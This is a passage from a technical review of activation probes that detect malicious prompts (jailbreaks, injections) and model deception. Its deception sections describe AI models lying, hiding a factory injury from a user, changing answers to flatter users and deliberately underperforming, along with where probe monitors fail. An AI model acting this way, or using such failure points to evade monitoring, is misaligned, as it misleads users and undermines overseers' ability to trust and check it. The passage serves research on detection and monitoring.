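A detection rate of 44.6% implies an AUROC of about 0.84 if the probe wrongly flags about 6% of harmless prompts, as it does when Fomin holds out single datasets, and if scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. A probe trained without any dataset of plain harmful requests would then still usually score such a request above a harmless prompt. This could reflect a direction common to several kinds of attack, but it could also reflect differences between the sources, since the harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets.

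For jailbreaks, holding out the whole family makes almost no difference. The probe probably still had jailbreaks in its training data, because several of the mixed datasets contain them and belong to none of the four families. The result therefore may not show transfer from other kinds of attack. The result for injections is harder to explain this way, though some of the mixed datasets also contain injections.

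Detection rates also differed widely within a family, which the averages don't show. With one dataset held out, the Llama probe detected 91% of AdvBench requests and 43% of HarmBench requests. It detected 99% of the injections in InjecAgent, a benchmark of instructions hidden in the results of an assistant's tools, while the probe for Qwen3.5-2B detected none of them. A single figure for "injections" would therefore depend heavily on which dataset and model were used.

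### Do dataset shortcuts cause the gap?

The obvious explanation for the gap is that probes learn to recognise datasets. Fomin tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which are easier to interpret than the activation's own components. He trained a linear probe on these features. For each feature j, he compared its weight wⱼ in the full probe with its weight wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset i was missing from the training data:

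rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i

He called this number the feature's retention. A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A value near 0 means its usefulness depends on one dataset, and a negative value means its weight changes sign. One feature was much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, but it kept only 3% of its weight when one particular dataset was left out.

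Among the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin classed the 14 with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. The count rises from 7 at a cutoff of 0.3 to 28 at 0.7. He then ablated the shortcuts. If they had caused the poor transfer, performance on held-out datasets should have improved, but the average AUROC fell by 0.1 point. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the poor transfer.

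This counts against the 14 features Fomin identified, but not against dataset cues in general. The dictionary has 131,072 features, and he suggests that others compensate for the ones he removed. Some of the remaining features could carry the same information about the source.

In his second experiment, he removed the 16 directions that best identify the dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify a dataset apparently also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious. The effect differed sharply between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21 points on one collection of email injections and falling by 34 points on InjecAgent. He also tried reweighting the examples and training against a classifier that predicts the dataset, but none of these remedies came close to eliminating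 the gap.

The overlap may be unavoidable with these data. If one source consists entirely of injected instructions, the features that identify the source include those that make its prompts injections. Separating the two sets of features requires sources that contain both attacks and similar harmless material.

### Adding an instruction before reading the activations

In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), David and Fomin, who both work at the security company Zenity, kept the leave-one-dataset-out test but changed where the probe reads the activations. They added a short instruction, or suffix, after the user's message and trained the probe on the activation at the suffix's last token. This adds little computation because the model's stored results for the user's message can be reused. The system then discards the suffix before the model answers the original message, so the suffix doesn't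 affect the reply.

The most direct suffix instructs the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The model never writes this response, because the probe takes the activation first. To find out which part of the instruction helps, David and Fomin compared seven suffixes of similar length that all begin with the same two words. Each adds or changes one ingredient:

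1. An unrelated fact about the ocean tests whether any additional text helps.
2. A request to read the message carefully adds attention to the input, but no decision.
3. A request for a decision in ordinary prose adds the decision, but no fixed form of answer.
4. Two suffixes add a fixed form of answer, with grammar or length as the criterion.
5. Another keeps the form but names the classes "A" and "B", without saying what they mean.
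6. The last names the classes "malicious" and "benign".

The tests cover three models and nine datasets that contain malicious prompts. The AUROC for each held-out dataset is calculated from its malicious prompts and a pool of harmless prompts shared by all the datasets. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with using no suffix.

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
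|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Decide, in prose | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels do almost as well as the meaningful ones. A statistical test rules out an average difference of more than 2 points in either model. David and Fomin conclude that the improvement comes from the classification format rather than the criterion it names.

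The suffix can help without stating a criterion because the probe doesn't use the model's answer. The probe learns from labelled examples which activations go with malicious prompts, so the labels supply the criterion. The suffix only has to make information about the prompt easier to find at the last token. David and Fomin don't settle whether asking for a classification does this for any property of the prompt or only for maliciousness, which safety training may have made especially prominent. They propose testing the same suffix with a probe for an unrelated property, such as the type of task.

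### How much the classification format explains

The Llama results fit this account only roughly, since the suffix about classifying by length uses the same format but lowers the AUROC. The zero average effect of the suffix about reading carefully is also misleading, because it raised the AUROC by 7 to 9 points on two datasets but lowered it by 19 points on Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password. Without Mosscap, the average gain on Llama is 1.9 points for reading carefully and 4.2 points for the malicious and benign labels, so nearly half the benefit on the other eight datasets doesn't require a classification.

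The format matters even less for probes that combine activations from all tokens instead of only the last one, because most of their improvement comes from having any suffix at all. David and Fomin tested four such probes. At the main layer for Llama, the suffix with an unrelated fact raised the probes' average AUROC by 1.5 points, and the suffix with the malicious and benign labels raised it by 1.9. On Gemma, the gains were 2.0 and 2.7 points.

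The meaningful labels have a clearer advantage when false alarms must be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, they raised Llama's detection rate by 19.6 points compared with no suffix, while the A and B labels lowered it by 8.4. On Gemma, the meaningful labels raised it by 24.2 points and the A and B labels by 17.6. David and Fomin consider the size of these differences uncertain because detection at a single strict threshold varies considerably. But the meaningful labels did better than A and B on all nine datasets for both models, so a working monitor should probably name the real classes in its suffix.

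### When separate directions line up

David and Fomin report their most important result for shared directions in an appendix. For each source of attacks, they computed the mean difference between malicious and harmless prompts. On Gemma without a suffix, the average cosine between these directions was 0.18, an angle of about 80 degrees. With a classification suffix, the average was 0.90, or 26 degrees.

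They also computed a mean-difference direction from all sources but one and tested it on the remaining one. On Gemma, adding any suffix, including the fact about the ocean, raised the AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.93. Without a suffix, the AUROC was already 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen.

Without a suffix, Gemma's directions for different kinds of attack were nearly perpendicular and transfer between them was modest, which suggests that the model represents each kind separately. Adding a one-sentence suffix to the same attacks, with the model's weights unchanged, gave results that suggest the different kinds share a representation.

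Even without a suffix, the datasets were less separate on Gemma than the angles between their mean differences suggest. The logistic probe, trained on the other datasets, averaged an AUROC of about 0.92 on held-out attacks, and the best suffix raised this to 0.95. So a direction that worked across datasets existed without the suffix, but the mean differences didn't point along it. The suffix helped the mean-difference method find this direction more than it improved the logistic probe.

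The alignment doesn't fully explain why suffixes improve detection. David and Fomin argue that Llama and Qwen gained least because their directions were already aligned. This fits Qwen, but Llama gained slightly more than Gemma from the malicious and benign labels.

The common pool of harmless prompts also limits what the cosine of 0.90 can show. In the earlier calculation for a shared safe set, the cosine is 0.90 when the distance between the safe mean and the common centre of the attacks is three times each source's own offset, and 0.18 when that distance is about half the offset. The suffix may have moved all the attacks away from the harmless pool or reduced the differences between sources, but neither change would show that the common part represents malice.

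The choice of token and layer can matter as much as the suffix. When Fomin moved his Llama probe from the end of the user's message to the last token of the chat template, detection of held-out HarmBench requests rose from 43% to 65%, but detection of one set of email injections fell from 71% to 29%. In Gemma-4-12B, one of the probes that combine all tokens had an AUROC of 90.8% at layer 47 without a suffix. Moving to layer 40 raised it to 95.6%, about the same as with the best suffix at layer 47.

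Whether two dangers seem to have separate directions therefore depends on the prompt as well as on the layer and token. An easy check would be to repeat the measurement after a neutral suffix. If the directions then aligned, we could infer little from the original angle about whether the model can represent the two dangers together. If they stayed separate under several suffixes, the case for separate representations would be considerably stronger. A suffix could also introduce an error, since it might lead the model to combine information that it keeps apart when it simply answers a message. That would matter for a theory of how the model normally represents danger, but not for a monitor.

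David and Fomin state that they have not shown that the probe detects harmfulness. They argue that it doesn't rely on trigger words, because the labels A and B work and contain no attack vocabulary. But every prompt, malicious or harmless, receives the same suffix, so the suffix's words could never have distinguished the two. The worry is that the probe relies on surface patterns in the words of the prompts themselves, which were the same with every suffix. Schwarz's matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests would be a better test, because a suffix couldn't improve the ranking within a pair merely by making the sources of the prompts easier to tell apart.

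## Kinds of lying and deception

In the earlier sections, the danger came from what a user or an attacker asked for. A model can also do harm through its own answers, by telling people something false or by hiding something they need to know. Probes for this kind of danger usually use activations from the answer instead of the prompt. Researchers apply the words "lying" and "deception" to several different behaviours, which can overlap:

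| Kind | Example | Is the answer false? | Did someone ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The model names Berlin as the capital of France. | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Instructed lie | A prompt tells the model to give wrong answers, and it does. | Yes | Yes |
| Spontaneous deception | A sales assistant denies that a used car was in an accident. | Often | No |
| Flattery, or sycophancy | The model drops its own answer because the user prefers another. | Usually | No |
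| Omission | The model lists a drug's benefits and leaves out a serious risk. | Not necessarily | Sometimes |

A probe for false statements would flag honest mistakes as deception and miss deception by omission, where every sentence is true. A probe that detects an instruction to lie would miss a model that deceives without being told to. Instructed lies are the easiest kind to collect, but spontaneous deception is the bigger worry once a model is in use, so it matters whether a probe trained on instructed lies also detects spontaneous deception.

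### Five kinds of truth and two unusual lies

Ying and colleagues wanted to explain why some researchers find a single truth direction and others find many. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is that a model has directions of every degree of generality, some that work for all kinds of truth, some for a few kinds and some for only one. They tested it with true and false statements of five types:

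- Definitional statements are true or false because of what words mean, such as a claim about how many sides a triangle has.
- Empirical statements are about the world, such as the temperature at which water boils.
- Logical statements are about what follows from what.
- Fictional statements are about invented worlds, such as who carried the ring to Mordor.
- Ethical statements judge whether an action was wrong.

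Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true and 600 false statements for each of the first four types, and the ethical examples came from an existing dataset. The researchers presented each statement as the model's own answer.

They also built two sets of lies. For the sycophantic set, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography in which the user claims expertise and prefers a particular option. Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer to match the user's in 8.5% of cases, which count as lies. They paired each lie with an honest response to the same question and biography, except that the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

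In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label the true ones as lies. The table shows the main results for logistic probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | The same kind | above 0.95 |
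| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| One of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | about 0.28 |
| All kinds together | Each kind | about as high as the best individual probe |

Probes trained on one of the five truth types generally transfer well to the other four, and to some existing tests in which models lie about insider trading, play a deceptive role or deliberately underperform.

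The score of 0.28 partly reflects the choice of labels. If false statements also counted as lies in the expectation-inverted set, the same direction would score 0.72 on the five truth types. So the model's activations under the dishonest prompt carry some information about literal truth, but the ranking is reversed because the label now refers to the user's expectation. Relabelling wouldn't fix the poor transfer the other way, because a score near 0.5 stays near 0.5 when the labels are swapped.

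The form of the answers might also explain why a probe fails on sycophancy. In Ying and colleagues' example, the model says it believes the best answer is (D). Whether this is true depends on an option listed in the question, whereas "Berlin is the capital of France" states its whole content. A probe trained on complete statements might do badly on letters even without any pressure from a user. An easy test would be to instruct the model to choose wrong options on the same questions. If the probe detected these lies but missed the sycophantic ones, the failure would probably be due to sycophancy itself.

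### Why the weighted cosine predicts transfer

The first section derived a cosine between probe weights that accounts for how activations vary. Ying and colleagues compared a version of this weighted cosine with the AUROC of the transferred probe for every pair of datasets. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), while the plain cosine explained 56%. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs, including the definitional and empirical statements, where the AUROC was 0.99. In simulations with five different data distributions, the weighted cosine explained at least 95.7% of the variation and the plain cosine at most 55.3%.

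They leave the theory behind this nearly straight line to future work, but much of it follows from the earlier formulas. Assume again that both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, and that the test set is half true and half false. Let r be the separation that the transferred probe achieves, in standard deviations, and s the separation of the test set's own best probe. With the within-class covariance, the weighted cosine is r/s. With the covariance of the whole test set, which Ying and colleagues used, it becomes

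cosine = [r / √(4 + r²)] / [s / √(4 + s²)]

The correlation between a probe's scores and the labels is r/√(4 + r²). Like AUROC, it rises steeply at first and then levels off, as the table shows for s = 4.

| Separation of the transferred probe | AUROC | Cosine, within-class covariance | Cosine, whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
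| 3 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1 | 1 |

The AUROC is nearly linear in the last column but not in the one before it. The excellent fit is therefore mostly a mathematical consequence of how AUROC and the cosine work, and would appear for probes of any concept. The formula also can't predict transfer to a kind of lie for which there is no data, because it requires a probe trained on that kind. Anyone with the labelled examples to train that probe can run the transfer test directly. The result is more useful as confirmation, on real probes, that transfer can be good even when the plain angle is near 90 degrees.

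### Base models and chat models

Chat training seems to weaken transfer between ordinary falsehoods and sycophancy. Probes trained on the four types other than ethical statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. These scores also show that the multiple-choice format doesn't prevent transfer entirely.

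Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show which causes which. Models may become sycophantic because developers reward agreeable answers, and the change in the activations may be a by-product. The effect is also less robust than the Llama results suggest, since in two Qwen2.5 models it appears only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights. Following a single model through its chat training, as Maruyama and Pace did for categories of harm, would show whether transfer falls before or after the model becomes more sycophantic.

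### One general direction or a blend

The joint probe's success shows that one direction can detect all these kinds of falsehood, but it could do so without representing anything common to them, like the midway direction in the first section's worked example. This is possible even for the worst pair here, which has a transfer score of 0.28. Under the same assumptions as that example, if each kind has an AUROC of 0.99 with its own probe, the pair's mean differences are about 105 degrees apart, and the direction halfway between them still has an AUROC of 0.92 on both.

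Ying and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by erasing information from the activations. In their first method, they trained a probe on all kinds together, removed its direction, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on the logical statements to 100% on the insider-trading examples, and later directions also did well on every kind. After they then removed directions shared by smaller groups of kinds, new probes trained on a single kind still worked on that kind but were near chance on most others.

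The series of general directions is probably due to the method. If each step removed the average of the mean differences exactly, the remaining differences would sum to zero across kinds. Any direction that still separated some kinds correctly would have to separate others backwards, so there could be no second general direction. But removing a probe's weights usually leaves part of the mean difference, as in the ablation experiment by Shah and colleagues, and the next probe can use what remains. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not ideal for complete erasure.

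The specific directions could also reflect how the false statements were written. Many were made by adding "not" or changing a number, and the mix of methods may differ between types. A direction that works only for fictional statements, for example, could reflect how Gemini tends to falsify a plot instead of a separate notion of fictional truth.

Their second method used LEACE, which changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering a given label. After they erased truth for one type, new probes for that type fell to chance, but new probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data. This means the types don't all share exactly the same direction, but their directions could still be close, because even a small difference can be enough for a new probe. For example, if true and false examples are 10 standard deviations apart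 in each of two types, and the two mean differences are 20 degrees apart, erasing one still leaves a separation of 3.4 standard deviations for the other, which gives an AUROC of 0.99.

The effect on transfer is more informative. After the researchers erased one kind, some probes still worked on certain other kinds and failed completely on the rest, depending on which kind was erased. Ying and colleagues fitted a model in which each group of kinds may have its own shared subspace, with a penalty to keep the number of subspaces small. The largest subspaces in the fit belonged to groups of three to six kinds, rather than to single kinds or to all of them. This is some evidence for a patchwork, but the fitted model allows only positive contributions, so it can't represent a probe that ranks examples of another kind backwards.

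They also steered Llama-8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind improved this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction reduced it by about 7%. A direction specific to sycophancy reduced it even more. The effects are small, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. The test also favours directions computed from factual statements, because all its questions are factual. Still, these results are easier to explain if the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy than if it represents a single notion of truth that guides the model's answers.

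The joint probe seems more likely to be a blend of directions for different kinds of falsehood than a single general direction. Ying and colleagues tested it on the same kinds of falsehood it was trained on. A much better test of a general direction would be to train the probe on all kinds but one and test it on the one left out, as Fomin did with datasets of attack prompts.

### Probes matched to a type of deception

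Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that developers should train a probe for the type of deception they fear most instead of looking for a universal detector. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and used instruction pairs, in which the model received the same factual statement after an honest system prompt and after a dishonest one. They trained the probe to tell from the statement's activations which prompt came before it. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe got activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that makes the statement true or false. The probe should therefore detect an intention to deceive, or at least the instruction to do so, rather than falsehood.

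The 16 types of deception come from a 1991 book on human performance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an honest and a dishonest prompt for each. The honest prompt for evasion, for example, is an instruction to answer directly, and the dishonest one is an instruction to deflect or change the subject. To see which probes behave alike, the types were grouped by how strongly their probes' scores correlated across all the test data.

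| Types of deception | Average correlation within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure dishonesty | 0.53 |
| Backstab, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | only one type |

The 16 probes therefore seem to measure far fewer than 16 things. The groups also don't follow the meanings of the types very closely. The forgery prompt tells the model to fabricate details or evidence, and the counterfeit prompt tells it to make up sources or evidence, yet the two fall in different groups. Their honest prompts differ more, since one asks the model to admit what it can't verify and the other asks it to cite only sources that exist. The wording of both prompts in a pair affects the probe, so two probes may differ because of their honest prompts rather than the type of deception.

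The choice of prompt pair strongly affects how well a probe performs. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, factual datasets, layers and token positions, and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each factor explained.

| Factor | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual dataset | 2.5% | 4.5% |
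| Token position | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They wrote 57 prompt pairs, some of them controls about harmless behaviour such as joking, but compared only three layers in Gemma. Including very early layers would probably have increased the layer's share. The figures show that prompts deserve attention but don't establish that layers rarely matter.

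### What hindsight adds

Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers. A probe with a generic pair of honest and deceptive prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, had a mean of 0.721. Choosing the best matched probe for each dataset with hindsight raised the mean to 0.797.

| Dataset | Generic probe | Best matched probe |
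|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a false claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The largest gain is on lies told under pressure, where the generic probe tends to score truthful answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks about known software faults. The model answers truthfully, but the generic probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on overt lies classifies it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may respond to answers that are improper for the role, which resembles the problem with the expectation-inverted statements.

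Part of the gap between 0.721 and 0.797 comes from the selection. One of the datasets has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers, so an AUROC of 0.7 on it has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors this large, the best of them would appear about 0.13 better than it is. The real inflation must be smaller, because the probes share test examples and most of the datasets are larger. But it isn't negligible compared with a gap of 0.076.

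The ranking of the probes isn't all noise, however. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They report only the ranks, though the chosen probes' average AUROC on the other halves would give an unbiased estimate of the gain.

Natarajan and colleagues also generated a test set for each type of deception. The probe matched to that type beat the generic probe in 12 of 16 cases and was among the top three in 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. Many of the other probes also scored highly on several of these sets, and the researchers accept that the probes may partly detect an intention common to several types.

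These results are consistent with the success of the joint probe, because Ying and colleagues trained theirs on labelled examples of every kind, whereas Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on simple facts and tested it on unfamiliar situations. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on the test datasets instead, nine out of ten had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on new examples. Pooling that training data might well produce a single probe that worked on all ten datasets. The advice to match the probe to the threat makes most sense for developers who have no realistic examples of the deception they want to catch. Even then, the best matched probe for deliberate underperformance had an AUROC of only 0.657, too low for a useful monitor.

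### A different layer or a different direction

A probe trained on one kind of deception can also transfer poorly to another because the best layer differs between them. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this in Gemma 3 models with three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, deception by a character in a role-play, and answers that contradict the model's own belief. The table gives AUROCs for the 27B model, with each probe at the best layer for its training data.

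| Trained on | False answers | Role-play | Contradicted belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted belief | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Kumar compared three conditions in the two largest models to separate the effect of layer from the effect of direction. False answers could, for example, be easiest to detect at layer 20 and role-play at layer 30.

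1. The probe is trained on false answers at layer 20 and tested on role-play at layer 20.
2. The weights of the layer-20 probe are applied to role-play activations at layer 30.
3. A new probe is trained on false answers at layer 30 and tested on role-play at layer 30.

If the wrong layer caused the failure, condition 3 should do much better than condition 1.

| Condition | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
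|---|---|---|
| 1. Training kind's best layer throughout | 0.711 | 0.602 |
| 2. Old weights at the test kind's best layer | 0.622 | 0.441 |
| 3. New probe at the test kind's best layer | 0.663 | 0.574 |

Condition 3 did slightly worse than condition 1, and Kumar concludes that the directions for different kinds of deception are truly separate. The decline in condition 2 is unsurprising, since the weights come from another layer. Condition 1 is supposed to repeat the ordinary transfer test, but it scores 0.711 for the 12B model and 0.602 for the 27B model, while the transfer scores in the paper average only 0.575 and 0.418. Against those averages, condition 3 would be an improvement of 0.088 for the 12B model and 0.156 for the 27B model, so the conclusion depends on which numbers are right.

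The design is also limited because it may not pick the best layer for transfer. A probe for false answers has an AUROC above 0.996 at nearly every layer past the first third of the network, so its "best" layer is only slightly better than the others. Another experiment by Kumar shows how much the choice of layer can matter. He asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a poet, and applied a probe trained on ordinary answers. In the 27B model, the average AUROC was 0.485 at layer 27. At layer 34, a probe also trained without styled answers averaged about 0.92. Adding four of the styles to its training data raised the score on the other four from 0.92 to 0.98. Kumar credits the recovery to the more varied training data, but most of it came with the change of layer. Running the transfer test at every layer would rule out a mismatch much more safely.

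Separate directions don't explain some of the scores. If two directions were unrelated, the AUROC would be about 0.5, but the probe for false answers scores 0.15 on contradicted beliefs. It separates those answers quite well, but usually scores the honest ones as more deceptive. Both datasets must contain some common property that goes with deception in one and honesty in the other. That property could be style, since the false answers in the sample outputs tend to sound more enthusiastic than the honest ones.

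Kumar's probe for false answers evidently detects that the model is working under a deceptive prompt, whether or not its answer is false. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, depending on the model, the answer still contained the correct information despite the instruction to lie. In the two models he checked, the probe flagged these as reliably as the real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. It may be detecting an intention to deceive or just a trace of the prompt's words.

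### A perfect transfer table

The same problem can make transfer look far better than it is. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. He trained a logistic probe on one domain and tested it on the others.

| Trained on | Geography | Science | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Science | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
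| History | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All six transfer scores are perfect. Chance is an unlikely explanation despite the small sample, since a random ranking would put all 12 lies above all 12 honest answers only about once in 2.7 million attempts. The main problem is that every lie in every domain follows a prompt that invites the model to play a fiction game, while every honest answer follows a short, direct question. A probe that only recognised the fiction game would get the same scores. Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned the template instead of deception. In the one pair of domains for which he reports every layer, the AUROC is at least 0.965 throughout, as one would expect if the prompt's wording were enough to separate the lies from the honest answers.

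In another test, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, but this doesn't remove the template. A better control would use the fiction game for both classes and ask the model to stay truthful in half the cases.

Nyoma also tried a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. To compare models with different activation spaces, he described each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. These figures are lower than the earlier perfect scores, but they are better evidence that the lies have something in common, because the template changes between training and testing. However, the prompts in both games still contain an explicit request for a falsehood,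 which honest prompts lack. Prompt length may also affect the results. In the separate single-template test of transfer between families, matching prompt lengths reduced the AUROC of probes trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 from 0.96 to nearly 0, which Nyoma could not fully explain.

### From instructed to spontaneous deception

A probe can't rely on an instruction to lie if its training data contain none. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) used such data with Llama-3.1-70B. In the spontaneous setting, the system prompt states a fact and gives the model a reason to hide it. In one example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard led to an injury, and reporting this will bring heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. A language model judged whether each answer was honest, fabricated something or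 left out something important. In the instructed setting, the prompt states a fact and tells the model either to answer honestly or to deceive.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, answer tokens | Instructed answers | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, answer tokens | Instructed answers | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, answer tokens | Spontaneous answers | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous answers | 0.918 |
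| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous prompts, last token | 0.604 |

Probes transfer well in both directions between spontaneous and instructed deception, and almost perfectly from spontaneous to instructed. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it generalises better, or that its noisier labels make the probe less likely to rely on details of the setting. A simpler explanation, similar to the one for the household tasks, is that instructed prompts contain an order to deceive. A probe trained on them can rely on traces of that order, which are absent in the spontaneous setting. A probe trained on spontaneous deception must use something else, which is evidently also present in instructed lies.

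The two transfer scores aren't quite comparable, because the instructed probe was trained on the last token of the prompt and the spontaneous probe on the answer. Luikham used the prompt token because it gave the best transfer. Transfer also depended heavily on the layer. The instructed probe classified spontaneous answers with a balanced accuracy of 50% at layers 20 and 25, 64% at layer 30 and 87% at layer 35, although instructed deception was perfectly detectable from answer tokens at all four layers. A shifted threshold could explain some of the failures at the earlier layers, since balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold.

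A probe trained to classify spontaneous answers as honest, fabrication or omission recognised 93% of fabrications but 77% of omissions. When trained on instructed answers instead, it recognised only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions in the spontaneous answers, though it classified nearly all the honest ones correctly. These figures don't show whether it classified the deceptive answers it missed as honest, which a shifted threshold would cause, or as the wrong kind of deception. Some answers may also be wrongly labelled as omissions, because the judge sometimes flagged missing details that the user didn't need. In a check of 120 answers, the judge and a human rater agreed 82% of the time on whether there was an omission.

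Luikham computed the mean differences in the two settings from the answers and found that the cosine between them was 0.52 for fabrication (an angle of about 59 degrees) and 0.44 for omission (about 64 degrees). At the last prompt token, the mean differences were almost perpendicular and the spontaneous probe was close to chance, so whatever the answers have in common seems to become detectable only as the model writes them.

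Steering suggests that the directions affect behaviour in both settings. In the spontaneous scenarios where the model had fabricated something, of which there were only 29, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. Subtracting random directions made 35% honest, so these answers change easily. When Luikham added the directions, the instructed one produced far more fabrication, but the spontaneous one produced more omission.

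This is better evidence of a shared direction than the transfer between instructed lies, because no order to deceive links the two settings. But in both settings every prompt states the true fact, so a probe could succeed by detecting an answer that contradicts or leaves out something the model has just read. Such a probe would be useful in a monitor, but it might fail when the model has to draw on its own knowledge. Testing the spontaneous probe on the sycophantic answers that Ying and colleagues collected would show whether it does, because those prompts contain the user's opinion and the model has to supply the truth itself.
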